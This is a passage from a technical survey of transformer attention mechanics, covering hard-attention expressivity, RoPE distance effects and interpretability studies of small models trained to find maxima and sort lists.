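Leftmost attention cannot perform even the simplest recency task, reading the token immediately before the current one. Rightmost attention does this by giving every key the same score, because the latest visible position is always the preceding one. For leftmost attention, the preceding position would have to be the only visible match. An earlier result lets the proof assume that whether a key matches does not depend on the query. The query at position 3 must select position 2, so position 2 is also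 a match for the query at position 4. That query then selects position 2 instead of position 3.

This rules out a single attention step, but several layers together might still succeed. The full proof therefore translates the models into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Leftmost attention can express exactly the statements that combine "and", "or" and "not" with one operator, "at some earlier position, this was true". Rightmost attention can express everything in the full logic, which also includes "since".

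Rightmost attention is more powerful than leftmost attention because the mask hides later tokens. If the mask hides earlier tokens instead, leftmost attention is more powerful.

### Why fixed-precision soft attention sits with leftmost attention

Li and Cotterell (2025) prove in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that soft attention has the same limit. Under the same three assumptions, softmax transformers can recognise exactly the sets of strings that the earlier-position operator can define. By this measure, they are as powerful as transformers with leftmost hard attention and strictly weaker than those with rightmost hard attention.

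The mask is the only source of order in such a model, so later layers can distinguish equal tokens only by what came before them. The first b in a string differs from later ones because no b precedes it. The fiftieth and fifty-first b may differ only in how many b's precede them, and a model with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers can count only up to some limit.

In one direction of the proof, Li and Cotterell show that the logic can describe any such transformer. The weights sum to 1 and the smallest positive number a computer can store is fixed, so only a limited number of keys can have non-zero weights. Each head therefore adds up a limited number of terms, and the logic can describe such a sum.

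To show that a transformer can compute everything in the logic, they have to implement "at some earlier position" with a head that can fail. If the head spreads its attention over too many matches, every weight rounds to zero and it reports no match. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it can handle only one match, and that there are matches at positions 1, 3 and 5:

1. The first head correctly reports an earlier match at positions 2 and 3, but it reports nothing at positions 4 and 5, where there are two earlier matches.
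2. An MLP marks each position that is itself a match and has a reported earlier match. Only position 3 qualifies.
3. A second head looks for marked positions and finds one from positions 4 and 5.
4. An MLP combines the two reports, which gives the correct answer at every position.

The number of marked positions never exceeds the first head's limit, so the second head always works.

Strings such as "ba" and "bab" show why the logic cannot express which token is latest. A statement that uses the earlier-position operator once can express only which letters occurred, and both strings contain a and b. A statement with two nested uses can distinguish these strings but not "baba" from "babab". Li and Cotterell prove that for any depth of nesting, there is a longer pair of this kind that statements of that depth cannot distinguish, although one string ends in a and the other in b. Any transformer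 corresponds to a statement of some fixed depth, so it fails on some pair.

Their result can also be stated in terms of automata, simple machines that move between a finite number of states as they read a string. These transformers recognise exactly the sets of strings for which the smallest such machine never returns to a state it has left. A machine that checks whether a string begins with b settles into one state after the first symbol and stays there, but a machine that checks whether a string ends with b has to switch back and forth each time the latest symbol changes.

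The tie-breaking formulas are consistent with these limits because they don't satisfy the assumptions behind them. The formulas use position vectors or a growing scale, and they need more precision as the sequence gets longer. For example, a 16-bit floating-point number cannot distinguish position 2,048 from position 2,049.

### A learning experiment with first and last symbols

Li and Cotterell also tested whether trained models follow this boundary. They trained five-layer transformers with a strict mask and no position encodings to classify strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. For each task, they trained 15 models, using five random seeds at each of three learning rates, and counted the task as solved if at least one model classified every test string correctly. For comparison, they also trained LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time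 and update an internal memory.

| Task | Transformer, best run | Transformer, mean | LSTM, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string begin with b? | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Does the string end with b? | 64.8% | 57.3% | 100% |

Similarly, on a pair of mirror-image tasks, the best transformer reached 100% on the version the theory allows and 90% on the one it rules out. Li and Cotterell then trained transformers to predict the next symbol in these tasks and examined their internal representations. For the allowed task, a linear classifier could separate the states of the corresponding automaton. For the other task, the states overlapped, and even a nonlinear probe did not separate them perfectly.

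The results match the theory closely, but the theorem alone does not explain the failures. It concerns strings of every length, while these strings had at most 500 symbols and the models used 32-bit numbers. Li and Cotterell note that attention could cover all the earlier positions without any weight vanishing. At these lengths, a head could in principle build the $-1/j$ tie-breaker from the mask alone, because the strict mask makes the first position identifiable. The experiment is therefore evidence about what models learn in training as well as what the architecture can express. In these runs, the models did not learn a way to read the last symbol that also worked on longer strings.

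Deployed language models also differ from these models because nearly all of them use position encodings. Li and Cotterell show that, at fixed precision, position encodings add facts about position to the logic, but they leave open which facts common schemes such as RoPE supply. *Unique Hard Attention* suggests that an inability to find the latest match could explain why transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, and that ALiBi may work well because it helps approximate rightmost attention. Both explanations are plausible but go beyond the theorem, which covers only models without position encodings. Li and Cotterell also prove that the common mask, which lets a position attend to itself, makes such models strictly weaker.

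### RoPE turns distance into a sum of cosines

RoPE has no separate position term. It rotates the arrow that each pair of coordinates forms, and for a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ the pairs' contributions add up to

$$s(d) = \sum_p a_p \cos(d\,\theta_p + \varphi_p), \qquad d = i - j$$

where $\theta_p$ is the rotation speed of pair $p$. The amplitude $a_p$ is the product of the arrows' lengths, and the phase $\varphi_p$ is the angle from key to query before rotation. Both depend on the content of the tokens.

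For an ideal match, let the query and key be identical, with arrows of length 1 in every pair. All the phases are then 0, all the amplitudes are 1, and the score depends only on distance. With four pairs rotating at speeds of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, the scores are:

| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 31 | 63 | 628 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.00 | 3.54 | 2.56 | 1.96 | 3.78 | 1.87 | 3.79 | 3.76 |

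If the same token appears 3 and 6 tokens back, the more distant copy gets about six times the weight of the nearer one. A copy 628 tokens back scores higher than one immediately before the query. The fastest pair makes a full turn about every 6.3 tokens and the next pair about every 63, so at certain distances several arrows line up again. A real head has more pairs, often 32 or 64, and their speeds are not neat multiples of one another, so the arrows realign less completely. But the nearer of two identical tokens is still not guaranteed a higher score.

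### Average decay and the choice of base

Averaged over these oscillations, the score of an ideal match does fall with distance. A pair that rotates at speed $\theta$ stays roughly aligned while $d$ is much smaller than $1/\theta$. At longer distances, its cosine swings between −1 and 1 and averages about zero. The speeds fall geometrically from 1 to nearly $1/b$, where the number $b$ is called the base and is often 10,000. At distance $d$, the share of pairs that remain aligned is therefore roughly

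$$1 - \frac{\ln d}{\ln b}$$

With a base of 10,000, about three quarters of the pairs are still aligned at 10 tokens, half at 100 and a quarter at 1,000. The drop in score between two matches depends on the ratio of their distances, so moving a match from 10 to 20 tokens back lowers its score by about as much as moving it from 1,000 to 2,000. The average decay therefore barely separates matches 1,000 and 1,001 tokens back. In ALiBi, by contrast, each additional token lowers the score by the same amount.

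Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, distinguish this decay from an older argument for why RoPE favours nearby tokens. That argument shows that an upper bound on the size of the attention score falls with distance. But the score can lie anywhere below the bound, so a nearer key need not outscore a more distant one.

Men and colleagues instead ask how well a head can tell a similar token from a random one. Suppose the entries of the query and of a random key are independent, with the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a similar token's key equals the query plus some random noise with mean zero. The expected scores of the similar and random tokens then differ by

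$$2\sigma^2 \sum_p \cos(d\,\theta_p)$$

The sine terms cancel on average, and so does the part of the score that comes from the shared mean. This leaves the sum in the table above, multiplied by a constant. When this product is negative, a random token scores higher on average than a similar one.

Men and colleagues require the sum to be non-negative at every distance up to the context length, the longest text the model is meant to handle. They calculate the smallest base that meets this condition:

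| Context length in tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest base | 4,300 | 27,000 | 640,000 | 7.8 million | 510 million |

Their experiments support a limit of this kind. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2 with different bases on texts of 32,000 tokens. The models predicted text about equally well with every base. But on a retrieval benchmark, which asks about one sentence among many similar ones, accuracy dropped sharply once the base fell below the calculated limit. The model with a base of 200,000 predicted text best but scored very poorly on this benchmark.

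They also trained a model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens with a base of only 100. It could retrieve information from only about the last 500 tokens. It could retrieve information from further back after they fine-tuned it on longer texts with a base of 10,000.

Men and colleagues note that the limit is not strict, because information can travel further by passing through several layers. Llama 2 was released with a context length of 4,096 tokens and a base of 10,000, below the calculated lower limit of 27,000. The calculation also assumes that the entries of queries and keys are independent, but training can concentrate a head's match in a few slowly rotating pairs. Such a head could keep its match term over much longer distances than the average suggests.

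Choosing the base involves a trade-off similar to choosing the slope in ALiBi. For an ideal match with 64 pairs of amplitude 1, doubling the distance lowers the average score by about 4.8 points if the base is 10,000, and by about 3.2 points if it is a million. The higher base therefore allows matches over longer distances but weakens the preference for the more recent of two matches.

### Phases let a RoPE head prefer any distance

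The decay described so far depends on the phases being zero. If the phases vary randomly with content, each cosine averages to zero at every distance, and RoPE on its own favours neither end of the sequence. If training gives the phases a pattern, the head can prefer almost any distance.

A head can favour keys exactly three tokens back by setting each phase to $-3\theta_p$. The score becomes $\sum_p a_p \cos((d-3)\theta_p)$, which peaks at a distance of 3. With the four speeds above and amplitudes of 1, an otherwise ideal match scores 4 at a distance of 3 but only 1.96 at the query's own position. The learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can produce these phases by rotating the query arrows relative to the key arrows before RoPE is applied. Setting each phase to $-\theta_p$ makes the head favour the preceding token.

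A single pair can also approximate the tie-breaking term from the start of this section. Suppose all queries share one arrow in that pair and all keys share one arrow, so that the pair's contribution depends only on distance. With a speed of 0.01, an amplitude of 10 and a phase of $\pi/2$, the pair contributes $-10\sin(0.01d)$. This falls by about 0.1 points per token at first and so favours recent keys, much like a slope in ALiBi. With a phase of $-\pi/2$, the sign changes and the pair favours older keys.

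Either preference holds only up to a distance of about 157 tokens, where the sine peaks and the preference starts to reverse. A pair with a speed of 0.0001 keeps its preference up to about 15,700 tokens, but it needs an amplitude of 1,000 to produce the same slope.

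## Small transformers trained to find the maximum

A hand-built attention head can pick the largest number using one coordinate per key. The Max-of-K models of Gross and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether training finds the same solution.

Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP or layer normalisation. It reads four integers between 0 and 63, and its answer is the integer with the highest output score at the last position. The residual stream, queries and keys all have 32 dimensions. The embeddings start out random, so 46 and 47 are at first unrelated symbols, and the model has to learn from the task that 47 is larger.

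Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models, each from a different random seed, on 384,000 random lists. That is under 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible lists, so a model could not reach high accuracy by memorising them. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all possible lists correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across seeds.

### The token part and the position part

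Written out for query token $q$ and key token $k$ at position $j$, the split of the score into a token part and a position part is as follows. Here $p_4$ is the last position's vector and $\bar p$ is the average of all four, and the model divides both parts by $\sqrt{32}$ before the softmax:

$$\underbrace{(e_q + p_4)\,M\,(e_k + \bar p)^\top}_{\text{token part}} \;+\; \underbrace{(e_q + p_4)\,M\,(p_j - \bar p)^\top}_{\text{position part}}$$

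The token part is a table of 64 query tokens by 64 key tokens. The position part has only four columns, one for each place in the list.

Leaving $p_4$ out of the token part can hide what the head does. The LessWrong tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* describes separately trained models of the same width and vocabulary, for lists of two to six numbers. For lists of two, a plot of the QK matrix from token embeddings alone showed no interpretable pattern. Adding the position vectors showed that larger keys got higher scores for every query.

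The four-part split of the score suggests why. A fixed key-position vector adds the same amount to every entry in a row, so it cannot change which key scores highest. Any ordering along a row must therefore come from the query's position vector, through the position-token term $p_i M e_j^\top$. The maximum rule requires a constant query, and the last position's vector already provides one.

### The learned size direction

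Gross and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the token part. This method expresses a table as a sum of simple tables, each the product of a list of query numbers and a list of key numbers, scaled by a number called the singular value. The largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. The ratio between them averages 620 across the seeds.

In this dominant component, all 64 entries on the query side are close to 1/8, which is what a constant list of length 1 must contain. The key side rises steadily with the token's number. To a good approximation the score is therefore

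$$s(q, k) \approx \frac{7800 \cdot \tfrac18}{\sqrt{32}}\, v_k \approx 172\, v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the key-side entry for token $k$. The entries rise by about 0.007 from one integer to the next. This is a learned size direction, and it matches the hand-built score $c\,x_j$ with $c$ at about 1.24. Since the query side is constant, the head hardly uses the query's number. These models show that training can put numbers in order along one direction, but they are no evidence that a head can compare a key with its query.

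The match isn't perfect. In the model Gross and colleagues examined most closely, some query tokens concentrate attention on large keys more sharply than others, which appears as faint bands across the table.

The position part is small, with entries averaging 0.31 points, about a quarter of the step between neighbouring integers. Setting it to zero barely changes accuracy (99.93% against 99.92%). A small position part is expected because order doesn't matter in this task, but the model had to learn it in training, since the position vectors could take any values.

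### From score steps to answers

The measured step averages 1.236 points per integer, so the larger of two adjacent numbers gets $e^{1.236}$, or 3.44 times, the weight of the smaller. How much attention the maximum receives depends on how close its rivals are and how many there are:

| Distance from maximum to rivals | One rival | Three rivals of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 53.4% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 79.8% |
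| 3 | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 97.9% |

In the column for one rival, the other two numbers are much lower and get almost no attention. The hardest lists for the head have one maximum and three copies of the next lower integer, such as 46, 47, 46, 46. In these lists, the maximum gets only about half the attention.

The answer can still be right because of the OV matrix. Its diagonal entries exceed the other entries by about 21.7 points on average, so the head copies the number it attends to. If this margin is equally large for 46 and 47, then with 53.4% of the attention on 47 and 46.6% on 46, the output score of 47 is higher by 6.9% of the margin, or about 1.5 points. That lead is enough, because the model's answer is the number with the highest output score. With equal margins, a fourth copy of 46 would flip the answer by cutting the share of 47 to 46%, but a list of four that includes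 47 has no room for one.

Real margins are uneven, which makes the output harder to predict when another number is close to the maximum. In the closely examined model, the entries within one row of the OV matrix typically span about 43 points, so a rival one step below the maximum can raise a wrong answer's score relative to the maximum's by as much as 13 points. That could exceed the copying margin over the strongest wrong answer, which is at least 7 points for about 96% of lists. Once the maximum is a few steps clear, the details of the OV matrix for smaller numbers barely matter, because the possible push falls to 1.1 points for a rival three steps below and 0.3 for one four steps below.

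Copying is unreliable for the smallest tokens. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row only for tokens above about 6.6, with some variation between seeds. A uniformly random list tests this only if all four numbers are below 7, which happens in about 0.014% of lists. A training run would therefore contain only about 55 such lists, which probably explains why the models never learned to copy these tokens well.

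The smallest tokens cannot account for most of the errors, though. An average error rate of 0.08% is roughly 13,000 wrong lists per model, and only 2,401 lists consist entirely of numbers below 7. The rest of the errors more likely come from lists in which another number is close to the maximum. The spread in error rate between seeds is also larger than the average, so a few poor models probably make a large share of the errors.

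### What the accuracy proofs add

Singular values and ablations show that an account of the model is roughly right, but Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. One proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A shorter proof has to rely on an account of how the model works. It must assume the worst case for anything the account doesn't cover, so a poor account gives a low bound.

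The cubic proof needs only about 34 million operations. It relies on a head's output being a weighted average. To cover the list 12, 47, 5, 30, the proof only has to check simpler lists with the same maximum and the same last number, such as 12, 47, 12, 30 and 5, 47, 5, 30. If the model gets all of these right, it must get the mixed list right too. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers (the maximum, the last number and one other), and it is called cubic because each of the three can take 64 values. It guarantees an average accuracy of 0.953.

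Gross and colleagues used the size direction to shorten the proof further. Because smaller keys get much less attention, they grouped together all numbers more than a set distance below the maximum and assumed those numbers have the worst possible effect on the output. This sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.702. A low-rank version also replaces the token part of the QK matrix with its dominant structure plus a bound on the remainder, and guarantees 0.675.

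It is tempting to read the drop from 0.953 to 0.675 as the share of behaviour that the size direction fails to explain. Most of the drop comes earlier, however, from the coarser grouping, and approximating the QK matrix costs less than three points. The same pattern holds for models trained on longer lists:

| Numbers in list | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Low-rank QK bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
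| 4 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

For lists longer than four, Gross and colleagues estimated the accuracy by sampling, because running the models on every list is infeasible. All the bounds in the table are averages over models.

When the bound is low, the model may still be correct on the lists that the proof cannot certify. Part of the shortfall comes from a gap in understanding, mainly of the OV matrix. Gross and colleagues could show that this matrix copies tokens, but not how it copies 64 tokens through 32 dimensions, and they found no shortcut for checking the copying.

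Another part comes from small leftovers that are hard to bound without a lot of computation. In the closely examined model, Gross and colleagues removed the size direction and a few other simple pieces from the QK matrix. What remained could change the difference between two keys by at most 1.85 points before scaling, or about 0.33 after it. Showing this requires multiplying four weight matrices. Methods that bound each matrix separately take less computation, but they have to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors add up. One such method gives a limit of 97 points, and a cruder one gives 2,732. When Gross and colleagues bounded the leftovers of the QK matrix using only singular values, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.284.

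Among proofs of the same type, models with a larger ratio of the first singular value to the second, which follow the one-direction account more closely, tend to get tighter bounds. For one type of proof, that ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation between models.

### Longer lists and larger models

With a fixed score step, attention to the maximum can become less sharp as a list grows. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a single-head model to output a feature of the largest item in a set of up to 16 items. Unlike the Max-of-K models, it has deep MLPs before and after the head. On sets of the sizes used in training, the head attended sharply to the maximum. On larger sets its attention spread out, eventually towards equal weight on every item.

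The cause is again that bounded scores cap the weight of any single key. If the spread between the highest and lowest scores is $\delta$, no key among $n$ can receive more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the attention. In Google's pretrained model Gemma 2B, reading about 4,000 tokens of code, the spread averaged 5.69 points across heads. A head with that spread can give no key more than about 7% of its attention. The Max-of-K heads have a far wider spread, about 78 points between key 0 and key 63, but adjacent numbers are only 1.24 points apart.

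Repeated numbers reduce the problem when the tokens are integers. Suppose a head with the Max-of-K step and no limit on length reads a very long list of random integers from 0 to 63. The weight on any single position shrinks towards zero, but the copies of 63 together receive about 71% of the attention, and every copy retrieves the same answer. Repetition doesn't help a head that must retrieve a feature belonging to one particular item, or the Max-of-K head if the list contains a single 63 and many 62s.

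Sharper attention helps only up to a point. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a softmax model's lowest score on a maximum-retrieval task rose from 24.1 to 43.4 with a much lower softmax temperature. Replacing softmax with entmax, which can give keys a weight of exactly zero, brought substantial gains. But if entmax comes too close to picking a single key, the model has no gradient to learn from.

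The Max-of-K results also depend on a setting that makes the model easier to interpret. Each number is one token, and its embedding is used only for this task. In a language model, the embedding of "47" is also used in dates, prices and addresses, and later heads read it after other layers have changed it. All 151 seeds reached much the same solution, so the size direction is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But they share one architecture and one distribution of training lists, so we can't conclude from them that a pretrained model would use such a direction.

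The accuracy proofs have not yet carried over to language models either. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to replace the hand-written analysis with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity across many layers into a shared set of features. The main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but for the full model the error terms are so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

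## Small transformers trained to sort

The trained Max-of-K heads rank keys the same way for every query. A head that sorts cannot do this, because under the next-larger rule the correct key depends on the number just written. Sorting models therefore show whether training can produce scores that rank keys differently depending on the query's number.

### The next-larger rule in trained heads

In January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained a transformer with one attention head and no MLP to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 14. It sorted every possible set of ten correctly. They computed its QK matrix and shifted each row so that the highest score was 0, which doesn't affect attention because softmax cancels such shifts. The rows followed the next-larger rule quite closely. The head attended almost only to keys larger than the query, and among those it generally gave smaller keys more attention.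 The OV matrix copied whichever number the head attended to.

The head ranked keys correctly only over the distances that were common in its training lists. It gave keys 6 or more above the query less attention than the query's own number. Ten different numbers between 0 and 14 leave only five unused, so the next number is never more than 6 above the current one, and the error does no harm for keys 7 or more above. A gap of exactly 6 occurs in only nine of the 3,003 possible sets, and the list with the highest loss contained one of them (0 and 6 through 14).

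In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly (2023) independently found the same pattern. Their model's attention head attended to larger numbers and gave more weight to closer ones. The pattern was clearest with a single head, and adding heads led to more complex algorithms.

The best-known model of this kind has one attention layer with two heads and no MLP. From the separator SEP onwards, it predicts the next number at each position. In *Mech Interp Challenge: October* (2023), Callum McDougall asked readers to work out how it sorts, and he published the solution in *Mech Interp Challenge: November* (2023). The heads follow the next-larger rule and copy the number they attend to, and SEP attends to the smallest number.

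This model's attention scores are less exact than that summary suggests. When three numbers $x < y < z$ lie close together, $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, but the model still predicts $y$ because the OV matrix compensates. Attending to a number raises that number's output score, slightly raises the scores of numbers just below it, and slightly lowers the scores of those just above it.

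Suppose these effects are +10, +4 and −4 points at full attention (the figures are invented). If $y$ gets 45% of the attention and $z$ gets 55%, $y$'s output score is 6.7 and $z$'s is 3.7. In this example $y$ wins as long as it gets more than 30% of the attention. Someone looking only at an attention plot would expect the model to make a mistake.

McDougall also found lists that the model sorts incorrectly. They contain large jumps between neighbouring numbers, which are rare in random training lists, so this model has the same weakness as Qi and Zhong's.

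### Sorting without order in the scores

None of these lists repeats a number, which suits the next-larger rule because the rule skips repeats. Qi and Zhong trained the same kind of one-head model on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 9 with repeats. It sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of a harder set.

A variant did much better. Its positions could attend to the whole input, and it produced all places of the sorted list at once. A million extra test lists turned up only two errors. But for most places in the output, its attention scores hardly distinguish between numbers. Keys 0 to 8 all get nearly equal attention, and the comparison takes place in the OV matrix. Up to scaling, the output score of a candidate answer $x$ for place $k$, counting from zero, is

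$$\sum_{a} \min(0,\, a - x) + \left(k + \tfrac12\right)x$$

where the sum runs over the numbers $a$ in the list. The last term comes from the beginning-of-sequence token, which receives more attention for later places. As $x$ rises, the score climbs at a rate of $k + \tfrac12$ minus the count of list numbers below $x$. For the list 7, 2, 9, 4 and $k = 2$, it keeps rising until three numbers lie below $x$. The peak is therefore at 7, the third smallest number.

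This model sorts well without a size ordering in its attention scores, so accuracy on a sorting task is not evidence that a head compares queries with keys. Qi and Zhong suspect that their less accurate model mixed the two methods. That model's scores were fairly even among 0 to 4 and followed the next-larger pattern among 5 to 9. When they used the same query regardless of which number the model had just written, accuracy rose to 100%, so the ability to compare with the current number had made the model worse at this task.

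### Two heads divide the number range

Urdshals and Urdshals used McDougall's setup, with lists of ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50, and tracked the two attention heads through training. The model learned to sort within about a hundred training steps. For a while, both heads copied overlapping sets of numbers. Later they divided the range into blocks, so that only one head copied each number. The heads in McDougall's model had also divided the range, with one handling numbers from roughly 28 to 37 and the other handling most of the rest.

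Both heads still attend at every position, but they divide the copying, with each head copying only the numbers for which its OV matrix has positive diagonal entries. The QK matrices then develop matching blocks, because for each current number a head has to rank only the larger keys that it also copies.

The division appeared without weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, although the blocks were less clean. It also appeared in models with three or four heads, where the extra heads took on other roles. Urdshals and Urdshals regard it as a simplification, because an estimate of the model's complexity falls as the heads divide the range. But *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, a forum post on the same project, reports no conclusive evidence that the division caused the fall.

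### Why smaller gaps need steeper scores

The number of blocks depends on the training lists. Urdshals and Urdshals explain this by the gaps between neighbours in the sorted list, which are 2 and 3 for the list 3, 5, 8. Random lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50 have an average gap of about 4.7.

Suppose the current number is 10 and the next two are 12 and 15. Within one block, scores should fall as keys get larger, so that 12 scores above 15. If they fall linearly, the difference between two keys' scores is the slope times the distance between the keys. With a slope of 1 point per integer, 12 scores 3 points higher than 15 and gets about 20 times the attention. If the next two numbers were 11 and 12, the difference would be 1 point and the ratio only 2.7. Lists with smaller gaps therefore need steeper scores to reach the same ratio.

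With weights of a given size, the scores in a row can fall only so far, so a block with a steeper slope covers fewer numbers. If the scores can fall by 20 points, a slope of 1 covers 20 numbers and a slope of 2 covers 10. The model can keep the scores steep in every block by switching to the other head for the next numbers.

To test this, Urdshals and Urdshals measured the slope of each block in the trained QK matrices:

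$$\nabla_{\text{block}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{w_{i,j} - w_{i,k}}{k - j}$$

Here $w_{i,j}$ is the score of query $i$ for the smallest key in the block, $w_{i,k}$ is its score for the largest, and $N$ is the number of rows. They averaged the blocks according to how often the training lists use them and divided by the overall size of the matrix entries so that models with larger weights would not appear steeper.

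If the explanation is right, the slope multiplied by the average gap should be about the same in every model. On the fitted line, this product rises by only about 13% as the average gap grows from 2.3 to 18.3, while the slope falls to about a seventh of its value. The blocks also get wider as the gaps grow.

This is good evidence that gaps and slopes are related, but weaker evidence for the mechanism. Urdshals and Urdshals changed the training lists, which shows that the lists affect the slopes, but they did not change the slopes inside a trained model to see whether it would then sort closer numbers better. The measure also uses only the two ends of each row, so it would miss a dip or bump between them.

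The ordering within a block is reliable only where training needed it. In the blocks next to the diagonal, which handle ordinary gaps, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.04. Three blocks farther from the diagonal were each used in less than 0.5% of cases, and their loss was between 0.30 and 0.62. In one, the slope had the wrong sign, so larger keys scored higher. These learned scores work mainly for pairs of numbers that are close together, whereas a hand-built next-larger score works for every pair.

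### When one head suppresses copying

The heads did not settle into separate ranges when the training lists were less varied. Urdshals and Urdshals removed many of the widely spaced lists from the training data, which lowered the average gap to 2.2. The heads first divided the range as before, but one head's blocks then shrank and disappeared. That head's OV diagonal then became negative for every number, while the other head copied every number. Because the two heads had similar QK matrices, they attended to much the same numbers, and the first head lowered the output scores that the second raised.

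Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy suppression, after a similar head that McDougall and others had found in GPT-2. In GPT-2 the suppressing head sits in a later layer than the copying heads, so it can respond to their output. In the sorting model both heads are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output.

Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average over the data left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and made the predictions less certain. So the head makes the model slightly more confident in answers that are already right, whereas one proposed role of copy suppression in GPT-2 is to reduce overconfidence. A head with a negative diagonal can increase confidence only if its overall effect favours the right answer over the wrong ones, and the replacement experiment does not show how this head does that.

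In the least varied datasets, the weights of one head shrank almost to nothing and the other did all the sorting. The outcomes follow the spread of the gaps:

| Training lists of ten numbers | Average gap | Variance of gaps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| widely spaced lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | one head sorts alone |
| same, fewer removed | 2.2 | 2.2 | copy suppression |
| same, fewer still | 2.7 | 3.9 | divided range |
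| gaps limited to 2–11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | one head sorts alone |
| gaps limited to 2–12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | copy suppression |
| gaps limited to 2–21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | divided range |
| random lists | 4.7 | 14.7 | divided range |

Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that when the gaps vary, a second head reduces the loss by more than the weight decay penalty on its weights. On simpler data, they think, weight decay shrinks that head until it can no longer be the main head for any block, so it either makes small corrections everywhere or does nothing. They did not test this by changing the strength of the weight decay.

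The average and variance of the gaps do not fully determine what the model learns, though. Random lists of 23 numbers, with an average gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.3, produced a model in which one head sorts alone. Lists of 22 numbers, with almost the same average and variance, produced one whose heads divide the range. Copy suppression appeared at neither length, although it did appear in lists of ten with similar values. Urdshals and Urdshals tried only a few random seeds, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

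### One attention stage or two

Longer lists drawn from the same range of numbers have smaller gaps between neighboring values. Models that learn scores suited to the gaps in their training lists may therefore fail on longer lists. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained on lists of up to 20 numbers. With standard training, accuracy on lists of 100 was below 1%. Accuracy improved when they also trained the model on the next-larger rule as a separate task, in which it had to find the successor of a number in the list.

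*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, by Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, shows that ordinary training can avoid the failure. Their models have two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, and no position encodings. In most experiments they learn to sort 16 different random numbers. Every model sorts such lists essentially perfectly, but models learn one of two solutions depending on their random starting weights.

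Gatmiry and colleagues distinguished two kinds of model by removing the second attention layer. This changed nothing in what they call single-stage models, but in two-stage models the share of correctly sorted lists fell to about zero. With both layers in place, the two-stage models sorted longer lists almost perfectly, even when a list contained every number in the vocabulary, while the single-stage models failed on longer lists.

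In a single-stage model, the attention head usually gives the correct next number the most weight but spreads some over larger numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues call the keys that receive noticeable weight the candidate set. With a threshold of 4% of the attention, this set contains about 3.6 numbers on average at the training length. Sometimes the model answers correctly even when a wrong number gets the most weight. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that the MLPs and the unembedding then select the answer from the candidates, which would resemble the correction by the OV matrix in McDougall's model.

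Smaller gaps make that choice harder. For $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. With numbers up to 256, it is about 15 for lists of 16, about 2 for lists of 128, and exactly 1 when the list contains every number. Lists of consecutive integers test the effect of small gaps directly. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 256 predicted only 89% of the numbers in a consecutive list correctly, even when the list was no longer than those in training. That is far too low to get whole lists right. Two-stage models made no errors. After training on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, single-stage models handled consecutive lists too.

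Each model can cross gaps up to some size and fails abruptly beyond it. This limit shrinks as the training lists get longer. Two-stage models typically cross larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

### How the two layers share the work

In a two-stage model, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. As the gap grows, the first layer attends less to the unsorted numbers and more to the separator and the numbers already written, neither of which can be the answer. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, most two-stage models still predicted the next number perfectly when the gap was 1, but not when it was larger.

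They also tested the division by redirecting attention to a chosen number and counting how often the model's answer changed to that number. In one test they redirected the first layer's attention, but only along the path that leads directly to the output, bypassing the second layer's attention. In the other they redirected the second layer's attention. They ran both tests on 23 two-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512. At a gap of 1, both interventions could change the answer, with large differences between models. By a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer had almost no effect, while redirecting the second nearly always worked.

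These interventions are good evidence that the second layer determines the answer at large gaps. The layers' roles are less clearly divided at small gaps. In one analysis without the second layer's attention, accuracy at gaps of 1 was close to chance when the current number was small and approached 100% only when it was above about 250.

### An upper bound passed to the second query

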